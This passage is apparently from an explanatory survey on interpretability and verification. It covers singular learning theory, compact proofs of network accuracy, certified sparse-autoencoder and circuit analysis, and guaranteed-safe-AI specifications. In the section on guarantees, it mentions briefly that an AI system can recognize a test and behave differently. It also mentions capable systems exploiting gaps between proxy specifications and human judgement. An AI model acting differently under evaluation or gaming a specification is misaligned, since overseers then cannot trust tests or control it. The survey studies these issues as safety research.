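The matrix has determinant $(1 \times 4 - 2 \times 2)/36 = 0$, so it is singular. Error 2 always has twice the influence of error 1, so $H \approx (w_1 + 2w_2)^2/6$. Raising $w_2$ slightly and lowering $w_1$ by twice as much leaves this approximation unchanged. If we replace error 2 with a misreading of "accept" as "reject" in the row for A and "accept", the new influence function is 1 on A, AB and AA and 0 on the other inputs. The matrix then has 1/6 and 3/6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is not singular.

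Murfet and Troiani find that, across all 30 types of error, only four independent directions have second-order curvature. For 24 of the types, a single misreading doesn't change the output on any of the six inputs. Some of these involve rows that the machine never uses in two steps, and others have no effect because the machine can't leave "accept" once it gets there. The remaining six types have two dependencies among them, which leaves four independent directions.

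A singular matrix doesn't always give a program more posterior probability. At an ordinary machine, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both zero, so trading error 1 against error 2 would make one of these probabilities negative. The trade-off therefore leads outside the space of noisy codes, as Murfet and Troiani acknowledge. Inside the space, the codes with $(w_1 + 2w_2)^2/6 \leq \varepsilon$ form a triangle of area $1.5\,\varepsilon$. This area shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as it would for two independent errors, so the dependency doesn't lower the learning coefficient for this pair. The 24 harmless types do lower it, because a code can move in those directions without leaving the space.

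### Error correction and separate control paths

Error correction is the clearest example of the link between a program's structure and its learning coefficient. Suppose one program reads a code bit once and outputs it, while another reads the bit three times and outputs the majority. Their outputs are identical if every reading is correct. If each reading is wrong with probability $w$, the first program outputs the wrong bit with probability $w$ and the second with probability $3w^2 - 2w^3$. When $w$ is near zero, $H$ is $w^2$ for the first program and about $9w^4$ for the second, so their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. With enough data, the posterior therefore gives more weight to the second program.

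Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. If there are $d$ allowed types of error and the machine's output survives any $C$ misreadings, then

$$\lambda \leq \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

For the voting program, $d$ and $C$ are both 1, and the bound gives exactly 1/4. For `detectA` with only the 24 harmless types allowed, the bound is 6, compared with 12 for a machine that corrects nothing.

The bound applies only to certain types of error, so it doesn't cover the full space of noisy codes. If a machine can misread any state, it can misread the one it needs in its last step, and no later step can correct the error. Correcting errors also requires extra rows, which can affect the learning coefficient. Whether adding error correction makes a machine more probable overall depends on the noise model.

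Another example machine sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with its own rows. A misreading in one group's rows can't affect the other group's inputs, so $g_i(x)\,g_j(x)$ is zero for every input when $i$ and $j$ belong to different groups. Separate control paths therefore show up as a block of zeros in the matrix.

This inference doesn't always hold in reverse. In `detectA`, the entry between the misreadings of "accept" in the two rows for A is zero, yet the machine uses both rows, one after the other, on the input AA. The entry is zero because the machine recovers from a single misreading in its first step. A zero entry shows only that no tested input is sensitive to a single misreading of each type.

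### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani generalise these results into a view they call structural Bayesianism. On this view, the posterior depends on how a program computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves, so Bayesian inference can favour one kind of internal structure over another. *Simple versus short*, the blog post that grew into the paper, calls the idea "correct and important".

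The bound and the voting example make the central claim plausible, but the paper's comparison of two machines doesn't demonstrate it. An earlier study had used random search to find another machine for the `detectA` task, and its table is noticeably different. Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines for a single type of error, where both have the same geometry, with $H \approx w^2/6$ and a coefficient of 1/2. It would be stronger evidence to calculate the full coefficients of two machines that solve the same task and find that they differ.

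Murfet and Troiani write that the posterior favours programs that predict "properly" as well as accurately. In practice, "properly" means with a low learning coefficient, which depends partly on how well the program tolerates errors. A program that misleads its users could tolerate errors just as well as an honest one, so this preference gives no particular reason to expect aligned behaviour.

### From Turing machines to neural networks

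Part of the mathematics carries over to networks. When a network fits its data perfectly, the second derivatives of a squared-error loss are also averages of products of the output's first derivatives. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ and should output $x$. Any weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ are correct. The output's derivatives with respect to the two weights are $w_2 x$ and $w_1 x$, which are proportional on every input, so the matrix of second derivatives is singular. But it is singular only because we can double one weight and halve the other without changing the output. Flat directions in other networks may have equally trivial causes.

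The interpretation in terms of misreadings doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a network uses the same value of a weight every time and never draws a fresh sample. Murfet and Troiani point out that most ways of making programs continuous would give no precise link between geometry and structure, beyond the flat directions that come from unused code, so they built their noise model from linear logic to get one. The weight space of a transformer was not built that way, and they present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends the related hypothesis that deep learning does something like a search for programs, and suggests using singular learning theory to make it precise.

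The results for Turing machines also depend on the encoding. In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so its structure disappears from the geometry. Murfet and Troiani accept this because they consider internal structure a property of how a particular universal machine executes a program, not of the table of rules alone. Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, by at most a constant, but no comparable theorem exists for this geometry. The problem may be less serious for neural networks, since an architecture already determines how the weights are used.

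A harder problem is that we have no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this and offer worked examples as evidence. Causal abstraction has rules for testing a proposed structure but allows too much freedom in choosing the map. Here, choosing the encoding fixes the geometry, but we have no independent test of whether we have read the structure correctly.

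Murfet and Troiani say the linear logic isn't necessary, since one could list the paths from each table entry to the output directly and count the harmful errors. They still prefer the logical version because it explains where those paths come from. Research on networks can mainly borrow the method of studying how small changes in different parts of a model combine to affect its outputs.

### Does singular learning theory apply to real networks?

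In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob questions a different part of the argument. Vaintrob accepts that, for a fixed network, Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows without limit. But a network has so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula could become accurate only after a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count.

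The formula also requires the singularity to be exact. Suppose the loss is $w^4$, which has a coefficient of 1/4. If a small imperfection changes the loss to $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$, the coefficient in the limit of infinite data becomes 1/2. But the added term only matters when $w$ is below about 0.01 and the loss is around $10^{-8}$, so the original coefficient of 1/4 would still predict the posterior's behavior well up to roughly 50 million examples.

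Vaintrob argues that realistic networks often lack such a range, because they have many directions whose curvatures differ gradually. One example is learning two matrices whose product approximates a given weight matrix. The difficulty depends on the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. In trained networks, most of these values roughly follow a power law, $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the 100th value is 0.16 and the 1,000th is 0.06, with no clear gap between large and small values. A singular model has to treat every value below some cutoff as zero. According to Vaintrob, the resulting prediction for the free energy doesn't even follow the right power law. Vaintrob leaves out much of the calculation, so this claim is hard to check.

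The other example is modular addition, the task on which a small network learned a Fourier transform. Vaintrob describes an analysis that matches experiments by treating each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. In that analysis, the leading term of the free energy comes from having many neurons, not from a basin around a singularity. That term's coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas singular learning theory predicts a rational number.

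Defenders of singular learning theory have replied to similar objections that scientists routinely use approximations that are exact only in a limit, and that experiments have to show when such an approximation is good enough. They also say that much of the theory concerns the difference between the average loss and the loss on a finite dataset. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the theory merely for using a limit, but it doesn't answer Vaintrob's examples, which concern whether the terms the theory treats as largest really are. Another approach is to work directly with volumes of weights. *From SLT to AIT* derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also holds when the data distribution changes, and relates it to the volumes that define the learning coefficient.

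Another gap is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior. Defenders expect posterior probabilities to explain much of what gradient descent does, but acknowledge that this explanation still has to be worked out.

Researchers can still measure related quantities in trained networks. They estimate the learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how much the loss rises. Murfet and Troiani cite Hoogland and colleagues, who connect the degeneracy of the loss with stages of transformer development, and Wang and colleagues, who use a refined coefficient to follow attention heads as they specialize. Vaintrob adds a study of modular addition, written with Nina Panickssery. It found that the estimate tracked the description length of the learned algorithm, and it compared the estimate between networks that generalized and networks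 that memorized.

Vaintrob thinks results like these are valuable but don't confirm singular learning theory. In the cases of interest, the estimates don't change with scale as the theory predicts, and the measurements would make sense without any singularity. Vaintrob prefers to call them thermodynamic, since free energy and similar quantities come from physics. On this reading, the coefficient can be a useful statistic for interpretability even if Watanabe's formula doesn't apply.

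These measurements also don't directly test structural Bayesianism, which concerns different programs with the same outputs. Researchers could test it by compiling two such programs into transformers of the same size and checking whether the estimated coefficients differ consistently between the programs across many versions of each.

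## Proofs about trained networks

Estimates of the learning coefficient come from sampling, so they can suggest facts about a network's structure but can't prove them. However, a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and some theorems about it are easy to prove. For example, we can prove that a network gets 99% of inputs right by running it on every input and counting the correct answers, which requires no understanding of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes that a correct explanation of the network should make a shorter proof possible, so the length of the proof can be used to test the explanation.

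### Why checking every input fails

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, which a computer can check one by one. But each additional number multiplies the count by 64, so there are about $10^{18}$ lists of ten numbers.

Checking every input is much harder for language models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ inputs of only four tokens. At a billion inputs per second, checking them all would take about 200 years. For ten tokens the count is about $10^{47}$. A proof about a language model therefore has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the model processes them.

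### Explanations that shorten a proof

The transformers in this experiment had one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 17, 20, 5, 3, the 20 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 17, and 98% of the total. In the list 19, 19, 19, 20, the 20 gets only 53%, which leaves much less room for error.

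Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given the weights of any transformer with this design, returns a lower bound on that transformer's accuracy. This soundness theorem needs to be proved only once. The second is a run of the program on the actual weights. The run is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the program computes the bound as if that part behaved in whatever way hurts accuracy most.

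One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, if no single smaller number can make the model answer incorrectly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. The program then only has to check lists made up of the maximum, the final number and at most one other number. The number of cases is on the order of $64^3 = 262{,}144$ instead of $64^4$. Shorter proofs also use the details of the attention pattern, for example by treating all numbers well below the maximum as a single worst case.

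| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of the network's parameters unexplained. At a fixed length, the bounds also tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. We would expect both trends if understanding shortens proofs, though Gross and colleagues call the evidence for them suggestive.

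The method avoids one weakness of causal abstraction, in which a flexible enough map can match an algorithm to an untrained network. A sound program can't return a high accuracy bound for an inaccurate network, whatever explanation it is given. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But a proof's length also depends on its writer's skill, and a proof of accuracy tests only the parts of an explanation that matter for accuracy. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the models.

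### Errors without structure

Short proofs lose accuracy mainly because they use the worst case for each part of a network separately. Suppose one part adds either 0 or 10 to the score of the right answer, and a second part adds 10 whenever the first adds 0, and 0 whenever the first adds 10. The total is always 10, but combining the separate worst cases proves only that it is at least 0. Gross and colleagues partly solved this by moving the average contribution of one part into the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

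Such a remedy requires a known pattern. Once researchers have separated out every pattern they can find, small errors remain that look like noise. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but we can't assume this in a proof. If we add 10,000 independent errors of plus or minus 0.01, the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100.

The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the product by its main pattern gives a small error. But if we approximate each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound is orders of magnitude too large, and the proof establishes almost nothing. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this, but it takes the computing time that the short proof was supposed to save.

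Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a network could have no short proof of its accuracy even if people understood it as fully as possible. A long proof would then be weak evidence of poor understanding. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates that assume typical noise, but such estimates would not be proofs.

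### Extending the method

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. These networks have 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of the 120 rearrangements. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. had already explained such networks in different ways. Wu et al. found further structure in the weights and proposed an explanation that accounts for both teams' observations.

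The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so a single run establishes how far the right answer leads on every input. The program then bounds how much the real network can differ from the idealized one. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

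This method proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and almost nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound, they found that many departed from their explanation in specific ways. Interventions were less able to detect a poor fit. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, the effects were still in the same direction. They caution, however, that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the informal explanation into a program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

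Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to MLPs. Earlier accounts of networks trained on modular addition described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the MLP computes it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

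Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of the frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Since the curve's slope is limited, a program can bound the error of the rectangles from their widths and positions without running the network on any of the 3,481 inputs. For the main model's four frequencies, the proven bounds on the error were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues could not find a low-compute way to prove how much.

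People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations at many layers from one shared set of features. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be a bound on the reconstruction error at layer $\ell$. If the layer can enlarge a difference in its input by a factor of at most $K_\ell$, and the crosscoder adds a new error of at most $e_\ell$, then we can take

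$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + e_\ell.$$

This bound grows quickly with depth, even for modest values of $K_\ell$ and $e_\ell$. With no initial error, and with every $K_\ell$ equal to 2 and every $e_\ell$ equal to 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,000 after twenty. The paper obtained informative bounds for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model.

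Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this average to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

### Verifying interpretable stand-ins

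Researchers often read a language model's features from a stand-in network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (which predicts an MLP's output from its input). The features explain the model only if the stand-in matches it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such stand-ins on five model families. They chose a word in each sentence and compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after a paraphrase. The mildest paraphrase replaced one earlier word with a synonym, and the next replaced all the earlier content words. In the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists, so two lists that share 10 of their 20 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

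| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
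| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These are averages over layers. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap was 0.27 after replacing one word with a synonym and 0.05, or about two shared features, after a rewrite.

However, the figures describe points that an optimizer found, which may not correspond to any of the paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence and drew a box around them, from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate. The optimizer then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which neither paraphrase produces. The paper's main example is a request about how to culture a sample, with "somebody" replacing "someone". Features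 related to biology disappear at a point that the optimizer found, but the paper doesn't show that they disappear for the reworded sentence itself.

A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the stand-in is flawed either, because the model itself may process the two sentences differently. A useless stand-in that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the largest difference, in any coordinate, between the stand-in's output and the activations it should match. Their verifier runs both networks on the whole box at once, as in abstract interpretation, and returns a range that must contain every possible difference. The optimizer finds a large difference that occurs in the box, so the largest difference lies between that value and the verifier's upper bound. In GPT-2, both values rose in later layers, so the growing difference between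 the stand-in and the model isn't just a result of loose bounds.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss that included the size of the verifier's range. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, though reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. When they used boxes of one fixed size, the median bound fell by 40% to 70% for most sizes but almost tripled for the smallest.

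Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed a test that guarantees they stay in the top 20. A feature passes if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this result to the fragility of the model, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. That is probably part of the reason, but the box also includes impossible activations, which make the test harder to pass.

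Ladner and Althoff built the box for each layer separately, from activations recorded at that layer. They didn't prove that every activation in one layer's box leads to one in the next layer's box, because the ranges widen too much between layers. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for such a proof. The certificates therefore apply to single layers and don't connect a sentence to the model's final output. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in could also lack a feature for some dangerous concept, and an auditor would then never see that concept.

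### Circuits with certificates

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits in small image classifiers. The algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit's output stays close to the network's output for every slight alteration of the given images. To check this, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input.

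They compared this with the usual approach, which tests the circuit only on sample images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average components, sampling | Average components, verifier | Average time, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
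| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit found with the verifier was robust, as the algorithm guarantees. Most of the sampled circuits were not, but adding a few components was enough to make them robust. However, sampling took less than a second, and the verifier doesn't scale to large language models. Another difficulty with language models, according to Barez and colleagues, is that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas many behaviours span many tokens.

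Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by exclusive-or, written $\oplus$. The components compute $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $v_6 = 0$. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
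|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

Removing components one at a time can get stuck at $v_1, v_2, v_3$, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel and must be removed together. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that a strict enough robustness requirement guarantees this, so their simple algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit. But even a cardinally minimal circuit needn't be the best explanation. Here, $v_1$ alone reproduces the output but leaves out most of what the network does to compute it.

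### How hard is the smallest explanation to find?

Complexity theorists have studied a related kind of explanation called a sufficient reason, a set of input features that fixes a network's prediction whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that even checking a proposed set is co-NP-complete for multilayer networks. One counterexample proves that a set is insufficient, but there is no known short proof of sufficiency that works in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete), because we have to search over sets and check each one against every setting of the remaining features. With 100 features, there are about $10^{30}$ sets. For a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, both problems are easy because we can rank the features by importance.

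Interactions between features are enough to make finding a smallest sufficient reason hard. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds the results. For such a model, the number of verifier queries needed grows only linearly with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that if each small network can take a few features as input, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions, the number of queries then grows exponentially in the worst case.

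The difficulty also depends on the question. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of features that preserve a prediction with at least a given probability. For a single prediction, finding a set from which no feature can be dropped is NP-hard even for decision trees. If we instead average over all the predictions in a fixed dataset, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, even for neural networks.

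Suppose a classifier with two yes-or-no features answers yes unless the first is 1 and the second is 0, and all four inputs are equally likely. The answer for the input (1, 1) is yes, and with no features fixed, a random input gets the same answer 75% of the time. If we fix the first feature at 1, this falls to 50%, so adding a feature made the explanation worse. Averaged over all four inputs, however, fixing the first feature raises the chance of getting the same answer from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when we fix another feature, so we can safely remove features one at a time. But the resulting explanation describes the average over a dataset and guarantees nothing about a particular prediction.

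Worst-case hardness means that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm finds the smallest explanation for every possible network. The proofs encode difficult puzzles in a network's weights. Ordinary training may rarely produce such networks, though someone could build one deliberately. Problems that are hard in the worst case can also be solvable in practice. One step in the search for cardinally minimal circuits is NP-complete, yet Hadad and colleagues report that modern solvers often handle it efficiently, and that some runs confirmed a circuit was as small as possible.

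No theorem shows that trained networks are easy to prove things about, either. But worst-case complexity doesn't explain the weak bounds in the experiments on finding the largest number or combining rearrangements. Those networks are small enough to check on every input, and short proofs about them still left much of their accuracy unproven or failed completely.

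## Specifications: what would have to be proved

The proofs about small trained models concern tasks with a known right answer, such as finding the largest of four numbers, so "correct" was easy to define. The hard part was proving that the network met the definition. Before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe, someone has to define safety and usually also describe the world in which the system acts.

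### The argument for guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the developers of powerful AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They want each system to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
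- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Let $A$ be the AI system, $S$ the specification, $\mathcal{W}$ the set of world models that we can't rule out, and $\delta$ the risk we are willing to accept. In a typical case, the verifier has to prove that

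$$\Pr\nolimits_W(A \text{ violates } S) \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{W}.$$

If at least one model in $\mathcal{W}$ is accurate, the real risk is at most $\delta$. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system, so it could cover a network that interpretability researchers can't explain. The verifier can also act as a gatekeeper that checks individual outputs instead of the whole system. It would let a plan through only if the plan came with a proof of its safety, so nobody would have to prove anything about billions of weights.

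The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. One premise is that testing can't provide enough assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human taking over. It probably fails less than once per million miles, but that estimate would no longer hold if human drivers later started driving more aggressively around such cars. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This premise is well supported, but it doesn't imply that a proof is available. That depends on whether people can write the specification, model the world accurately enough and find the proof.

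### A car that stays on the road

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, works through a case where all this is possible. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. A small neural network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in sideways velocity. The specification is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and no reading is off by more than 0.25 metres.

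The proof has three parts:

1. Any controller with a certain property, $\Phi$, keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network with another property, $\Xi$, gives a controller with property $\Phi$.
3. The trained network has property $\Xi$.

Let $r$ be the current reading, $r'$ the previous one and $c$ the controller's output. If nothing changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one, so it would end up at about $r + (r - r') = 2r - r'$. Property $\Phi$ requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

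$$|2r - r' + c| < 1.25.$$

Sensor error can put this prediction off by up to 0.75 metres, since the current reading counts twice, and the wind can add up to 1 metre. The car is therefore less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next reading will be within 3.25 metres of the centre, and the same argument applies to the next step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in the proof assistant Agda.

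The network never receives metres, though. Like most networks it works best on normalized inputs, so the program first converts each reading to $x = (r + 4)/8$. After this substitution, the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the condition on the network's output $y$ becomes

$$2.75 < 16x - 8x' + y < 5.25.$$

An engineer can check whether 3.25 metres is the right limit, but would struggle to recognize the second condition as a rule about staying on a road. People state properties about objects, while verifiers need them as conditions on input vectors. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about objects with proofs about vectors. Specialized verifiers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons, but they can't reason about arbitrary conversion code. Proof assistants can express the conversion, but the largest network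 verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Engineers have therefore had to write the same specification separately for training, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the three versions agree.

Vehicle is a typed language in which users write the specification once, in metres. Its compiler produces the other versions, including those for training and verification, which Daggitt and colleagues proved equivalent in a general sense. The Agda proof still relies on Vehicle's report that the verifier succeeded. The proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas real networks round them to between 4 and 32 bits, and this mismatch has already made some verifiers unsound. Finally, the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, so a gust that shifts the wind speed by 1.5 could still push the car off the road without contradicting the theorem.

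### From lanes to dogs to harm

The car is a favourable case because "on the road" is a statement about a distance.

| System | What people want | What they can write down | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane controller | The car stays on the road | A limit on a distance in metres | Assurance that wind and sensor errors stay within their limits |
| Image classifier | It labels dogs as dogs | Tiny changes to this photo don't change its label | A definition of "dog" in terms of pixels |
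| Chatbot | It doesn't harm the user | It never outputs a phrase from this list | A definition of harm and a model of what the user does next |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The formula $(r + 4)/8$ connects metres to the controller's inputs, but no such formula connects dogs to pixels, because the pixels also depend on the dog's pose, the light and the lens. People train classifiers because they can't define a dog in terms of pixels. A verifier can prove that no small change to a particular photo alters its label, but a person has to supply the correct label, and the proof doesn't cover other photos. Daggitt and colleagues accept that the lack of such definitions makes Vehicle hard to apply to vision or language. A better compiler wouldn't help, because it would still have no specification to translate.

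A whole system can be easier to specify than one of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we can state formally that a car must not hit anything, even if we can't state what it means for its object detector to be correct. But a proof that the car meets this specification would still need an assumption about how often the detector misses pedestrians, which would have to come from testing.

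"Do not harm the user" is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, so a specification of the text alone can't express it. They consider forbidding only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which contrast-consistent search failed to provide. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

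A proxy might agree with human judgement in ordinary cases, but a capable system searches for outputs that score well and can find cases where the proxy and human judgement differ. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more capable system therefore needs a more accurate specification.

The available tools still can't handle some specifications that people can formalize. The verifier that Vehicle uses accepts only linear conditions, and Vehicle rejects specifications that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every obstacle there is a safe way around it". Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. As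 with the search for the smallest explanation, NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out success in useful cases.

### Is the world model good enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules we could rarely measure a system's starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees.

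Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million guarantees at least 99.9%, but one in a thousand guarantees only about 37%. A better proof can't raise either number. Plans to align AI by formal proof often concentrate on the gap between the program and its specification, though the gap between the specification and the world may do more damage. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) treats whether a specification fits its purpose as entirely separate from whether a program meets it, and as not directly a technical matter.

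Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. For people, who are especially hard to predict, they say it can specify a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must then check. This avoids overstating how well the model can predict people, but it may mean that little can be proved. If the set allows a user to do anything after reading a message, hardly any message can be proved safe.

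They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The attacker's predictions might also come from a network that no person can audit.

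Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and it is a good reason to write assumptions down, but they can still be false once written.

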